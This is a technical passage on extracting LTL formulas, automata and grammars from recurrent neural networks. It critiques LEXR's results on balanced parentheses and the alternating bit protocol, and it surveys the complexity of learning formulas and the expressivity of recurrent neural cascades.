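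Trained networks show the same difference, though they count imperfectly. Weiss and colleagues trained one-layer networks with ten hidden units on aⁿbⁿ, the words with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, for n up to 100. The LSTM was right up to n = 256 and then began to reject aⁿbⁿ and accept aⁿbⁿ⁺¹. The GRU accepted aⁿbⁿ⁺¹ from n = 39 onwards, well inside its training range. A plot of the LSTM's cell state shows the count, which drifts because the gates are not quite saturated. If each a adds 0.99 and each b removes 0.98, for example, the error reaches a whole step after about 100 pairs. *Which Word Orders Facilitate Length Generalization in LMs?* (2025) reports the same pattern in its review of earlier experiments, where LSTMs learned aⁿbⁿ best but eventually failed on longer words.

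An LSTM on a real computer can't count forever, even with perfect gates. Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024), in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, spell out the convention behind these results, which limits the number of fractional digits but not the size of the whole-number part. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 16,777,216 changes nothing, so the network's language is regular. But its DFA could need millions of states, which would make it useless as an explanation.

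### Twelve queries

Ghosh and Neider put twelve queries to their network. LEXR reached 100% accuracy on nine of them. On the other three, it timed out in every run, and its last conjectures averaged about 54% accuracy. No formula was larger than size 8. The table groups the queries by the balanced words that satisfy them.

| Queries | Balanced words inside the query | LEXR's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
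| ⊥; G l; r; a U r; F(l ∧ X G ¬r); F l ∧ F r ∧ ¬F((l ∨ a) U r) | none | ⊥ | 100% |
| G a; ¬F(l ∨ r); G(l → ¬F r) | those made only of a's | G a or G ¬(l ∨ r) | 100% |
| F l ∧ F r ∧ F((l ∨ a) U r) | all that contain parentheses | ((a U r) → r) ∧ (a U X(a U r)) | time-out |
| ⊤; G(l → F r) | all | ((F l) U ¬(F l)) ∧ ¬((¬F l) U r) | time-out |

(The paper prints G(l → ¬F r) in two versions, but the balanced words inside it are the same for both.)

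None of the nine successes involves counting. A network that rejected every word containing a parenthesis would produce the same nine answers. Some of the queries also test less than they seem to. F((l ∨ a) U r) is equivalent to F r, just as F(a U b) was to F b, so the last query in the first row requires a word to both contain and not contain an r. G a and ¬F(l ∨ r) are equivalent over this alphabet, yet LEXR returned a formula of size two for one and size five for the other. A learner that always finds a smallest formula should have returned the smaller one both times, and Ghosh and Neider don't comment on the difference.

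The three failures are the queries that still allow balanced words containing parentheses. Mayr and Yovine's automaton method was more accurate than LEXR on three queries, which must be the same three because LEXR scored 100% on the others. The method's automata averaged at least 44 states for every query, so the more accurate explanations were harder to read.

### A condition that every balanced word meets

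For the whole language, LEXR's last conjecture was

((F l) U ¬(F l)) ∧ ¬((¬F l) U r)

The first half of the formula means only that the last symbol is not an l, although the formula looks as if it might describe nesting. The first half requires a position where F l is false, with F l true at every earlier position. F l is true up to and including the last l, and false after it. If the word has no l, the first position meets the requirement. Otherwise, the position must come after the last l, and there is one unless the word ends in l.

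In the second half, (¬F l) U r can be true in two ways. Either the word begins with r, or ¬F l is true at position 1 and an r follows later, in which case the word has an r but no l at all. The negation rules out both. Altogether, the formula accepts a word if

- it does not end in "(",
- it does not begin with ")", and
- it contains a "(" if it contains a ")".

Every balanced word satisfies this formula, but so do llr, lrr and arla, which are not balanced. The formula checks the two ends of the word and whether certain symbols occur, but not how often they occur.

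Ghosh and Neider's paraphrase is hard to follow because it translates the operators one at a time. They paraphrase the first half as "eventually left parenthesis appears until in every position onwards left parenthesis does not appear". A reader would probably conclude that the word must contain a left parenthesis, but aaa satisfies the formula. They describe the second half as a ban on words where the left parenthesis never appears until there is a right one. That sounds as though some "(" must come before the first ")", which would exclude arla, or a)(a. The formula for that would be ¬((¬l) U r). The extra F in the actual formula changes the meaning. At the first position of arla, ¬F l means that the whole word has no left parenthesis, which is false, so the ban does not exclude arla.

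They warn that this formula carries no PAC guarantee and that we can't infer from it exactly what the network learned. It would agree with a perfect network on 60.1% of uniformly random ten-symbol words. The empty answer ⊥, which rejects every word, would agree on 96.3%, because only 2,188 of the 59,049 possible words are balanced.

LEXR's formula for the query about words with both kinds of parenthesis is worse, with no clear relation to the rule. It accepts words whose first two parentheses are "(" and ")", and words that begin with ")" and whose next parenthesis is also ")". So it rejects the balanced word llrr and accepts the unbalanced word rr.

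### Formulas for a limited depth

LTL can describe balanced words exactly if we limit their depth. For depth 1, the parentheses have to alternate, beginning with "(" and ending with ")". Let N abbreviate ¬l U r, which means that the next parenthesis, counting the current position, is a ")". Then

¬N ∧ G(l → X N) ∧ G(r → ¬X N)

is the formula we need. The first part excludes words whose first parenthesis is ")". The second part requires the next parenthesis after every "(" to be a ")". According to the third, the next parenthesis after a ")", if there is one, must be a "(". The table checks three words.

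| Word | N at each position | ¬N at the start | G(l → X N) | G(r → ¬X N) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| larlr | F T T F T | true | true | true | accept |
| llr | F F T | true | false | true | reject |
| llrr | F F T T | true | false | false | reject |

T and F in the second column stand for true and false. The formula rejects llr, which LEXR's formula accepted. It also rejects llrr, which is balanced but has depth 2.

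To allow more depth, we need formulas that look further ahead. Let C_d mean that from here on the count falls below its current level before it rises by d. Let D_d mean that it falls by d before it rises above its current level. For d = 1 both are simply N. For larger d, we can build them from the previous pair:

T_d = (l → X C_{d−1}) U (r ∧ X D_{d−1})

C_d = C_{d−1} ∨ T_d

D_d = D_{d−1} ∧ T_d

T_d is true if the next time the count moves d levels away from some value without returning to it, the movement is downwards. For d = 2, this means that two closing parentheses in a row come before two opening ones in a row, if we ignore the a's. Balanced words of depth at most d are then the words that satisfy

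¬C_d ∧ G(l → X C_d) ∧ G(r → ¬X D_d)

The middle part requires every "(" to have a matching ")" before the count inside it rises by d. The other two parts exclude any unmatched ")". One rejects words where the count falls below 0 before ever reaching d, and the other rejects words where it falls from d to below 0. With d = 2, and with l for "(" and r for ")", the formula accepts llrr and rejects llr and lllrrr.

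Each additional level adds seven subformulas, so the size is 7d + 6. Another formula might be slightly smaller, but its size must still grow with d. The network accepts lᵈrᵈ and rejects lᵈ⁺¹rᵈ, and by the proof in the section on parity, a formula can distinguish these words only if its X operators are nested at least d deep, which is exactly the depth used above.

| Depth limit | Formula size | DFA states | Share of balanced 20-symbol words within the limit |
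|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 3 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 20 | 4 | 22.2% |
| 5 | 41 | 7 | 97.8% |
| 8 | 62 | 10 | over 99.99% |

The usual argument for formulas over automata fails here. The DFA for depth 8 has one state for each count from 0 to 8 and one for errors. If it is drawn as a row of circles with arrows for counting up and down, a reader can see the rule at a glance and guess how it continues. Few people would recognise parentheses in the formula of size 62, and even the depth-1 formula is larger than any formula LEXR returned for this network.

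### Tests that never go deep enough

LEXR's timed-out formula gives a condition that is necessary for balance but not sufficient. It fails on words of three symbols, and almost any reasonable sample exposes the error, which is why the verifier kept rejecting LEXR's conjectures. A depth-limited formula is also wrong, but it can be right on every word in the sample and pass the verifier's test with its PAC guarantee intact. By the table's figures, if the verifier drew only 20-symbol words and half of them were balanced, the formula for depth 5 would err on about 1.1% of the words, well below the 5% that Ghosh and Neider tolerated.

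Automaton extraction has this problem too. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU and an LSTM on balanced parentheses mixed with the letters a to z, using about 44,600 words with nesting depths of up to 11. Every automaton their method produced was correct up to some fixed depth, and every counterexample raised that depth by one. After 400 seconds, the automata for both networks were correct to depth 8. When the researchers searched for counterexamples by random sampling instead, the automata were correct only to depth 2 for the GRU and 3 for the LSTM.

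The depth-8 automata agreed with the networks on 99.98% of the training words. That leaves about nine disagreements, so either balanced words of depth 9 to 11 were very rare in the training set or the networks got them wrong too. The search also found a word with unbalanced parentheses that the GRU accepts, despite its perfect score on the training set.

The depth limit in the explanation may partly reflect a limit in the network. A GRU can't count without limit, so a depth-limited rule may describe it more accurately than "balanced parentheses". An LSTM can have a limit as well. *On the Linguistic Capacity of Real-Time Counter Automata* (2020) notes that a saturated LSTM can test whether a counter is at most 5, while a classical counter machine can only test for 0. As with parity, we can test the network directly. We can feed it words such as lⁿrⁿ and lⁿ⁺¹rⁿ for increasing n and see where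 it misclassifies them.

Recent benchmarks differ in how they test length and nesting depth. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) tests aⁿbⁿ for every n up to 1,000 beyond the largest value in training, but it tests balanced parentheses only on the balanced words with at most ten symbols. None of these is deeper than 5, so a network that can track only five levels would pass. *Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization* (2026) uses words of up to 2,560 symbols with thirty kinds of bracket, also with a maximum depth of 5. This tests whether a network can remember over a long distance, but the language is still regular because its depth is bounded. Its DFA would need about 25 million states to track which brackets are open and in what order, too many to help a reader. *MapFormer* (2025) varies length and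 depth separately, with words up to four times as long as in training and up to twelve levels deeper.

### Adding counts to the logic

If the network counts, the obvious remedy is a logic that counts. Alsmann and colleagues use one in their work on state space models, where they show that this kind of counting requires numerical precision that grows with input length. Their logic extends the version of LTL that looks backwards from the last position. In that version, P φ means that φ is true now or was true earlier, and H φ means that φ is true now and was true at all earlier positions. The logic adds the term #φ, which is the number of positions up to now at which φ is true, and a formula may compare sums and differences of such terms with a constant.

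Their example is the language aⁿbⁿcⁿ, which needs two comparisons:

H((a → ¬P(b ∨ c)) ∧ (b → ¬P c)) ∧ (#a − #b = 0) ∧ (#c − #b = 0)

The first part requires every a to come before any b or c, and every b to come before any c. The other two parts require equal numbers of a's, b's and c's.

| Word | Order correct? | #a − #b | #c − #b | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aabbcc | yes | 0 | 0 | accept |
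| aabbc | yes | 0 | −1 | reject |
| abcabc | no, an a follows a c | 0 | 0 | reject |

Balanced parentheses are even simpler in this logic:

H(#l − #r ≥ 0) ∧ (#l − #r = 0)

Under the counting formula, a string is balanced if closing parentheses never outnumber opening ones and the two counts are equal at the end. This rule is correct at every nesting depth, and it is the one most people would give. For this network, the counting logic is clearly more readable than plain LTL.

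No algorithm can decide for every formula of this logic whether any word satisfies it, or whether two formulas mean the same, although both questions are decidable for plain LTL. The proof uses machines with two counters, which, as Weiss and colleagues recall, can compute anything a computer can if given unlimited time. A word can list the steps of such a machine, with symbols for raising, lowering and testing each counter. A formula can require that each step follows correctly from the one before, and that a counter has been raised and lowered equally often whenever the word lists it as 0. The formula is then satisfiable exactly if the machine halts, and no algorithm can decide that for all such machines.

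LEXR's verifier would still work with counting, because it only evaluates formulas on particular words and can keep the counts as it reads. The learner would need more work, because the argument that the loop ends when an exact formula exists depends on there being finitely many formulas of each size. A comparison can contain any whole number, so there would be infinitely many unless we capped the numbers.

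Counting also fails when there are two kinds of brackets. In the word ([)], each kind is balanced on its own, but the pairs cross. A more complicated formula can't fix this. There are 2ⁿ possible sequences of n opening brackets, and each needs a different ending, so anything that reads the word once has to distinguish all of them. Evaluating a formula with k counting terms from left to right takes k counters and a fixed number of bits. After n brackets, these can have at most a constant times (n + 1)ᵏ combinations of values, which is less than 2ⁿ when n is large enough.

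The saturated LSTM has the same limit, since log n bits of memory can also represent only polynomially many states in n. *A Survey of Neural Networks and Formal Languages* (2020) accordingly places the languages that LSTMs recognise within those that counter machines recognise. MapFormer cites experiments in which LSTMs tested on two kinds of brackets did not generalise beyond their training range, while networks with an external memory that can imitate a stack did.

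### Extracting a grammar

A context-free grammar describes nesting directly, with rules that refer to themselves. For our parentheses three rules are enough, where ε is the empty word:

S → l S r S, S → a S, S → ε

We derive llrr by applying the first rule, applying it again to the S between l and r, and replacing every remaining S with ε. Adding a second kind of bracket requires only one more rule.

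In *Synthesizing Context-free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Yellin and Weiss (2021) derive context-free grammars from the kind of automaton sequence that extraction produces. Each automaton approximates the language a little better than the one before, as with the automata that gained one level of depth at a time. Just as a person could guess the automaton for depth 4 from those for depths 1, 2 and 3, their algorithm looks for the pattern by which the automata grow. It states this pattern as a set of rules and converts them into a grammar.

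The grammar is still a guess about depths that nobody has tested. Yellin and Weiss report that the network's accuracy falls as nesting gets deeper and matching brackets move further apart, and they suggest using the grammar alongside the network to classify words correctly. That is sensible for someone who wants the right answers, but as an explanation of the network, the grammar is wrong on exactly the words where the network fails. If the network breaks down at depth 9, a depth-8 automaton may have higher fidelity than the grammar.

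*Extracting Context-Free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks using Tree-Automata Learning* (2021) restricts the search to visibly pushdown grammars, in which each symbol determines whether the parser adds something to a stack, removes something or leaves it alone. For example, "(" adds and ")" removes. The learner proposes a grammar, and the test for counterexamples combines random search with A*, a search method that explores the most promising candidates first. The restriction also allows a program to decide whether two grammars that divide the symbols in the same way describe the same language, which no program can do for context-free grammars in general.

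| Description | One kind of bracket | Two kinds | aⁿbⁿcⁿ | Can a program decide whether any word is accepted? | Whether two descriptions are equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL | to a fixed depth | to a fixed depth | no | yes | yes |
| LTL with backward counts | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Context-free grammar | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Visibly pushdown grammar | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |

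Grammars are compact, but they describe how to produce the accepted words rather than what those words have in common. Ghosh and Neider see the same drawback in automata. To show that a grammar rejects llr, we have to argue that no derivation produces it, whereas we can easily see that llr violates the counting formula because its final count is 1.

Visibly pushdown grammars can't describe every kind of nesting, either. Bollig and Khmelnitsky (2021) give palindromes as an example in a published comment on the method. In a palindrome, the same letter has to go onto the stack in the first half and come off it in the second. The user must also tell the learner in advance which symbols open and which close. This is obvious for parentheses, but for a network trained on machine logs it may be what the user hoped to find out.

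## The alternating bit protocol: when a formula exists but is not found

No LTL formula describes parity or unlimited nesting, so LEXR could not have found one however long it ran. The rule of the alternating bit protocol can be written in LTL, but when Ghosh and Neider put ten queries to a network trained on the protocol, LEXR answered most of them with a formula that does not match it.

The protocol sends messages over an unreliable connection. The sender labels each message with a bit and resends the message until the receiver acknowledges that bit, then uses the other bit for the next message. The four symbols in the alphabet are msg0, ack0, msg1 and ack1.

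### A rule with a formula

Ghosh and Neider took the task from Mayr and Yovine, and Mayr draws the protocol as an automaton with four states in a ring. At the start state, ack1 loops and msg0 leads to the second state. There msg0 loops and ack0 leads to the third state, where ack0 loops and msg1 leads to the fourth. At the fourth state, msg1 loops and ack1 leads back to the start. Any other symbol leads to a rejecting state that the automaton never leaves, so the complete automaton has five states. Ghosh and Neider's expected answers fit this automaton if only the start state accepts. An accepted word is then zero or more ack1's followed by any number of complete rounds, such as msg0 msg0 ack0 msg1 ack1.

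This automaton has no counter. After any word, it is either in the rejecting state or in the state that belongs to the word's last symbol. Reading the same word again leads to the same state or to the rejecting one, never back to where the automaton was before. The language is therefore star-free, and this formula defines it:

(ack1 ∨ msg0) ∧ G((msg0 → (msg0 U ack0)) ∧ (ack0 → (ack0 U msg1)) ∧ (msg1 → (msg1 U ack1)) ∧ (ack1 → ¬X(ack0 ∨ msg1)))

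The word must begin with ack1 or msg0. A run of msg0's must be followed by an ack0, a run of ack0's by a msg1, and a run of msg1's by an ack1. The symbol after an ack1, if there is one, must be ack1 or msg0. The formula has size 20, and a shorter one may exist.

LTL can define the language of the alternating bit protocol because the symbols themselves carry the bits, so a formula doesn't have to track whether the number of messages so far is even or odd. If the alphabet had only msg and ack, the same automaton would accept n repetitions of "msg ack" exactly when n is even, and LTL could not define its language.

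### Ten queries

The automaton method was more accurate than LEXR on five of the ten queries, and the two were about equal on the other five. LEXR's formulas were smaller on eight. The table compares a typical answer to each query with the correct one for a network that has learned the protocol perfectly. It paraphrases the longer formulas.

| Query | Correct answer | LEXR's answer |
|---|---|---|
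| G ack1 | G ack1 | G ack1 |
| ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ |
| no ack1 | ⊥ | a formula of size 8 equivalent to ⊥ |
| no msg0 | G ack1 | msg1's and ack0's in any order, possibly none, then only ack1's |
| no msg1 | G ack1 | only ack1's, or anything that ends in ack0 and then only ack1's |
| no ack0 | G ack1 | only ack1's, or msg0 first and a msg1 before any ack1 |
| ack0, msg1 or ack1 is missing | G ack1 | msg0 first and some other symbol later |
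| ack0, msg1 and ack1 all occur | the full rule with at least one round | msg0 first, and some ack0 with an ack1 directly before it or anywhere after it |
| ⊤ | the full rule | ack1 last, and a msg1 directly after every ack0 |
| every msg0 has a later ack0, every ack0 a later msg1, every msg1 a later ack1 | the full rule | ack1 last, and an ack0 directly after every msg0 |

LEXR gave the right answer to three queries. The right answer to five queries is G ack1, a formula of size two, but LEXR returned it only when the query was G ack1 itself. Ghosh and Neider report that LEXR's answer for "no msg0" has the PAC guarantee, although that answer accepts msg1 ack1, which the protocol forbids.

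Such answers may arise because the network accepts words like msg1 ack1 or because the learner overlooked a smaller formula. The second explanation is plausible, since the answer for "no ack1" has size eight although ⊥ would have been enough. The same doubt applies to the email network, where any answer larger than ⊥ seemed to prove that the network had wrongly accepted a word. That inference holds only if the learner finds a smallest formula.

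The last two rows have the same correct answer because every word that follows the protocol satisfies the last query, but LEXR's answers to them contradict each other. The answer for ⊤ accepts msg0 msg0 ack0 msg1 ack1 and rejects msg0 ack0 ack0 msg1 ack1, while the answer in the last row does the reverse. The protocol allows both words. Each formula expresses part of the rule but also forbids repetition that the protocol allows.

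### A small formula that LEXR missed

The protocol formula is large, so a failure to find it is no surprise. A network trained on F(a ∧ X b), "an a with a b directly after it", gives a clearer example of a failed search. With the query ⊤, LEXR found this formula in 16 seconds. With the query F c, the right answer is

F c ∧ F(a ∧ X b)

which has size eight. LEXR reached its limit of 400 seconds, and its last conjectures had an average size of 6.9 and an accuracy of 56.9%. The automaton method reached 99% with an average of 43.7 states, although six are enough. (The main table gives that method 382 seconds on this query, while the appendix says it timed out too.)

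A typical last conjecture was F(X b) ∧ (a U ¬(X b)). It requires a b somewhere after the first position, and it also requires that either the second symbol is not b or the word begins with ab but not abb. The formula does not include c, even though the query selects the words that contain a c.

Ghosh and Neider suspect that LEXR would find the right answer with more time, but a simple count suggests that a different search would find it within the time limit. Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde (2023), in *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard*, describe a naive learner that tries all formulas in order of size. It computes each formula's truth value at every position of every sample word from the stored values of the formula's parts. Over three letters, with the operators ¬, X, F, G, ∧, ∨, → and U, only about 3.9 million formulas have a syntax tree of at most eight nodes. A new counterexample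 never makes a refuted formula correct, so one pass through this list would serve all rounds of LEXR's loop. A compiled program needs little time to check four million formulas on a few dozen short words.

The same method would be impractical for the protocol formula. The formula's syntax tree has 30 nodes, counting repeated parts separately, and there are nearly 10³⁰ formulas of that size over four letters.

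### How L* builds an automaton

The automaton method has an advantage over LEXR's learner because its algorithm, Angluin's L*, can select which words to test. L* uses two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether the network accepts a particular word. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if it isn't, must return a counterexample.

L* keeps a table whose rows stand for beginnings of words and whose columns stand for endings. An entry is 1 if the network accepts the word formed by joining the beginning and the ending. If two beginnings have different rows, the network accepts one and rejects the other when some ending is added to both, so the automaton needs separate states for them.

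Mayr works through the language (ab)*, which includes the empty word. At first the only ending is the empty one. The empty word has the entry 1 and a has the entry 0, which gives two states. To find the arrows, L* extends each beginning by one symbol and matches its row to a state. The entries for b and aa are 0, so both lead to the state for a. The entry for ab is 1, so it leads to the state for the empty word. The resulting automaton wrongly accepts bb.

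Given the counterexample bb, L* adds b and bb as rows. The rows for a and b now have the same entry, but appending b to each gives ab, which is in the language, and bb, which is not. L* therefore adds the ending b as a column.

| Beginning | Nothing added | b added | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty word | 1 | 0 | start, accepting |
| a | 0 | 1 | the next symbol must be b |
| b and bb | 0 | 0 | rejecting, whatever follows |

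The automaton with these three states is correct. If the language is regular, the work grows only polynomially with the number of states in the smallest automaton and the length of the longest counterexample.

Running the network on a word answers a membership question. For equivalence questions, Mayr and Yovine use the same random test as LEXR, with the same PAC guarantee if the automaton passes. Because the network's language may not be regular, they limit the number of states and the length of the words in membership questions. If L* reaches a limit, it returns its last automaton without the guarantee.

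Weiss and colleagues look for counterexamples by dividing the network's state space into regions, starting with a single region that contains every state vector. They build a rough automaton of the network by treating each region as one state and using the first vector that reaches it to determine its outgoing transitions. They then follow this automaton and the one from L* in parallel.

Suppose two words lead to the same region but to different states of the L* automaton. Since L* always produces a smallest automaton, some ending must be accepted from one state and rejected from the other. Weiss and colleagues append this ending to both words and run the network on them. If the network and the L* automaton classify either extended word differently, that word is a counterexample. Otherwise the network also accepts one extended word and rejects the other, so the region was too coarse, and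 a support vector machine (a standard classifier) splits it in two.

Every counterexample found this way is real, and every state of the final automaton reflects a difference in how the network treats actual words. But the search can end with the two automata in agreement while the network still differs from both, and Weiss and colleagues give no guarantee against this.

Random tests can also make the result unstable. In 20 runs on one poorly trained network, Mayr obtained 11 different automata with between 4 and 27 states. His protocol network had a measured error of 24.7%, and the extraction runs on it produced automata with either two or four states. The protocol needs five states, so none of these automata describes it. The network had not learned the protocol either, so this is not an extraction error.

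### What a reader gets from each

For the protocol, the ring of four states is easier to understand than the formula of size 20, because it shows the order of a round and a reader can trace a word through it. The formula is better for explaining why a single word is rejected. For example, msg0 msg1 ack1 is rejected because it breaks the rule that a run of msg0's must lead to an ack0, and the explanation does not need the other three rules.

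Mayr's online shop shows the same difference in a case where the network made a mistake. He trained a network on sequences of actions such as opening a session, adding a product to the cart, emptying the cart and buying its contents. The network made one error on about 16,000 test words. One of the extracted automata has five states, and like most of the others it rejects a sequence in which the customer empties the cart and then buys without adding anything. The network accepts this sequence. The missing rule fits in one formula:

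G(empty → ¬(¬add U buy))

It means that after emptying the cart, the customer makes no purchase before adding another product. In an automaton, this rule is spread over several arrows, and a reader has to check every path from "empty" to "buy". But the automaton shows which actions are possible at each stage of a session, while a reader of formulas would have to combine all the rules to work this out.

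An LTL formula can be far larger or far smaller than an equivalent DFA. Over {a, b}, the formula F(a ∧ X⁷¬X⊤) means that there is an a with exactly seven symbols after it. The formula has size 13, but a DFA must track the last eight symbols and needs 2⁸ = 256 states.

In the other direction, from automata to formulas, the known bounds are much worse. For counter-free automata on infinite words, Boker, Lehtinen and Sickert published a translation in 2022 that can produce formulas of triply exponential length. This is an upper bound, so practical automata may have much shorter formulas. The protocol's automaton certainly does, because its state depends only on the last symbol. Such automata need only one rule per symbol, so the formula grows at most with the square of the alphabet's size. It would therefore be sensible to extract the automaton first and translate it into the protocol formula.

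### The difficulty of finding a small formula

The learner must find the smallest formula that accepts one given set of words and rejects another, a problem researchers have studied separately from neural networks. *The Complexity of Learning Linear Temporal Formulas from Examples* (Fijalkow and Lagarde, 2021) proves that it is NP-complete for three sets of operators: X with ∧, F with ∧, and F and X with both ∧ and ∨. No known algorithm solves an NP-complete problem in polynomial time in the worst case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

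The proof for X with ∧ shows where the difficulty comes from. Formulas with only these operators can only specify which letter appears at which position. Suppose a formula must accept a word made only of a's and reject several words that have b's in various places. It must require an a at a set of positions that includes at least one b from each rejected word. Choosing as few positions as possible is the set cover problem, which is NP-complete.

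Fijalkow and Lagarde also claimed that for X with ∧, no polynomial algorithm could guarantee a formula smaller than about log n times the minimum size, where n is the number of words. Mascle and colleagues corrected this and gave an algorithm that stays within a factor of three. To derive such a factor, suppose the last position a formula tests is p. The formula needs p − 1 X's to get there, so its size is at least p. Even if it tests every position up to p, its size is only 3p − 2. We can therefore find the smallest p that works and test all positions up to it at which the wanted words agree.

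Mascle and colleagues classified the problem's complexity for every selection of operators from F, G, X, ∧ and ∨, without negation. For a fixed alphabet, the problem is NP-complete if the selection contains X with ∧, X with ∨, F with ∧, or G with ∨, and solvable in polynomial time otherwise. The hardness results for selections without X still hold if formulas may use negation. None of these results covers the until operator, which LEXR's learner uses. Mascle and colleagues report that Bordais, Neider and Roy (2025) included until in a study with a somewhat different setting.

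Gold showed in 1978 that finding a smallest DFA for a fixed sample is also NP-hard. L* avoids this problem because it can query the network on words it chooses, while LEXR's learner must work with the counterexamples it receives. This is probably one reason why the automata were often more accurate. LEXR has access to the same network, so it could let its learner make such queries too.

These theorems describe how the effort grows in the worst case. They do not explain why LEXR missed F c ∧ F(a ∧ X b), which has size eight and is small enough to find by enumeration. They do make it unlikely that any learner will reliably find a smallest formula once the rule is as large as the protocol's.

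### Faster learners

A learner can run faster by searching only some formulas, or by not guaranteeing that it returns a smallest one. *Scalable Anytime Algorithms for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic* (Raha, Roy and colleagues, 2022) does both. Its algorithm first generates "directed" formulas, which require certain symbols to occur in a fixed order, either at fixed distances or with any gap between them. It then combines promising ones with "and" and "or", preferring formulas that classify many words correctly for their size. It also generates the negations of directed formulas. The algorithm can return the first combination that fits the sample, and it uses any remaining time to look for a smaller one. Raha and colleagues report constructing formulas an order of magnitude larger than earlier methods could.

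The answer that LEXR missed is of this kind, since F c and F(a ∧ X b) are both directed formulas. But the method cannot express the protocol. The protocol accepts a word made of many complete rounds, but rejects the same word with one msg0 added at the end. If there are enough rounds, a directed formula is true of both words or of neither, because any pattern it could match at the end also occurs earlier. Combinations of such formulas cannot distinguish the two words either.

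LEXR could use this learner without losing its PAC guarantee, which depends only on the verifier's tests. But the loop might then run forever even if a correct formula exists, because the learner would no longer always return a smallest formula.

Some researchers search for formulas by training a neural network. Fronda and Abbas (2022), in *Differentiable Inference of Temporal Logic Formulas*, build a recurrent network whose cells compute temporal operators. Wherever the formula could take several forms, the network has one weight for each option. Training adjusts these weights, and rounding leaves only one nonzero, so a reader can read the formula directly from the network. The number of layers limits how deeply the formula can nest, and gradient descent is not guaranteed to find a smallest formula. *Learning Finite Linear Temporal Logic Specifications with a Specialized Neural Operator*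 (2021) also uses a neural component, designed for LTL on finite words.

In their review of the field, Mascle and colleagues judge that algorithms tailored to particular fragments, such as the one by Raha and colleagues, work best in practice. They also mention that enumeration runs efficiently on graphics processors, as Valizadeh, Fijalkow and Berger showed in 2024. Enumeration looks like the better choice for finding LEXR's missing formula of size eight, because it keeps the until operator and finds a smallest formula.

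### Several formulas for one sample

A perfect learner would still face a problem that no amount of speed can remove, because a sample rarely determines a single formula. Raha and colleagues use the example of a robot that collects waste in an office (o) and empties it into a container (c), passing through a hallway (h) on the way. One run is a good example and another a bad one:

- good: h h h h o h c h
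- bad: h h h h h c h o h h

They suggest F(o ∧ F X c), "the robot visits the office and later the container". At least three other formulas also fit. One is h U o, "the robot stays in the hallway until it reaches the office", which has size three and is the smallest. Another is X⁴ o, "the fifth place is the office", and a third is ¬F(c ∧ F o), "the robot never visits the office after the container". The table shows how the formulas differ on new words.

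| Word | F(o ∧ F X c) | h U o | X⁴ o | ¬F(c ∧ F o) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h o c | true | true | false | true |
| h c o c | true | false | false | false |
| h h h | false | false | false | true |
| h h h h o | false | true | true | true |

More data does not necessarily favour the intended formula. Raha and colleagues add two bad runs in which the robot crosses a wet area (w), and extend their formula to F(o ∧ F X c) ∧ G ¬w, which has size ten. But in both new runs the fifth place is the hallway, so X⁴ o still fits and is half as large. A learner biased towards small formulas would choose this coincidental formula over the intended one, as probably happened with the email network.

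Fronda and Abbas also found, on larger data sets, that quite different formulas had similar error rates. They argue that if many formulas explain the data equally well, it is less reasonable to regard any of them as an explanation. This objection is strong when we have only the data, but weaker for a trained network, because we can run the network on new words.

If two LTL formulas are not equivalent, a program can find a word that one accepts and the other rejects. A single run of the network on that word then shows which formula is wrong about it. LEXR could have done this with the two formulas it returned for the full protocol rule, which differ on msg0 msg0 ack0 msg1 ack1.

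## Networks that never leave the reach of the logic

When LEXR times out, the user can't tell whether no formula exists or LEXR didn't find one. For some architectures, theorems guarantee that, whatever the network's weights, some LTL formula describes its language.

A lower bound on expressive power states that, for every LTL formula, some network of a given kind recognises the formula's language. An upper bound states that every network of that kind has an LTL formula that defines the language it recognises. An engineer who wants to train a network on a temporal rule needs the lower bound, but only the upper bound guarantees that a formula exists to explain the network. Simple recurrent networks with unrestricted connections satisfy the lower bound because they can recognise every regular language. Those languages include parity, which LTL cannot express, so the upper bound fails for these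 networks.

### Neurons in a row

In a recurrent neural cascade, the recurrent neurons stand in a row. Each receives the current symbol, its own previous state and the states of the neurons before it, but nothing from the neurons after it. This leaves about half the connections of a fully connected network, and engineers can grow a cascade during training by adding one neuron at a time. A neuron with tanh activation updates its state x by

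x' = tanh(w·x + v)

where w is its recurrent weight and v is a number that a feedforward network computes from the symbol and the earlier neurons.

Knorozova and Ronca (2023) proved in *On The Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Cascades* that if all recurrent weights are positive, the regular languages that cascades recognise are exactly the star-free ones, which are the ones LTL can define. For the lower bound, they show how a single neuron can act as a flip-flop, a one-bit memory that can be used to build all counter-free automata. For a neuron with recurrent weight w = 2, a state is low if it is at most −0.707 and high if it is at least 0.707.

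- If v is at least 2.89, the next state is high, whatever the state was before.
- If v is at most −2.89, the next state is low.
- If v is between −0.53 and 0.53, a low state stays low and a high state stays high.

To recognise F a, we start the neuron at −1 and set v = 3 for a and v = 0 for every other symbol. On the word bab the state becomes −0.96, then 0.79, then 0.92, and further b's bring it to about 0.96 and keep it there. The toy network with the factor 0.9 lost the record of an a after seven symbols, but this neuron keeps it indefinitely. It also tolerates noise, because any v between −0.53 and 0.53 preserves the bit. The recurrent weight must be greater than 1, since otherwise the neuron would drift to the same value from every starting state.

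The upper bound depends on how the network behaves when its input repeats. With a positive weight, a larger x always gives a larger x'. So if the neuron receives the same v repeatedly and its state rises at the first step, it rises at every later step, and since it can't exceed 1, it converges. The later neurons then receive converging inputs, and their states converge as well. An automaton with a counter has to keep switching between states when the same word repeats. A converging state can't represent this, because Knorozova and Ronca require the automaton's state to depend continuously on the network's.

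The positive weights and the absence of cycles are both necessary. Suppose two flip-flop neurons form a cycle, each receiving the other's state as input, and both start low. At every *a*, each takes the opposite of the other's previous state, and at every other symbol, each keeps its own. Both switch at every *a* and so compute the parity of the number of *a*s, which a cascade with positive weights can't do.

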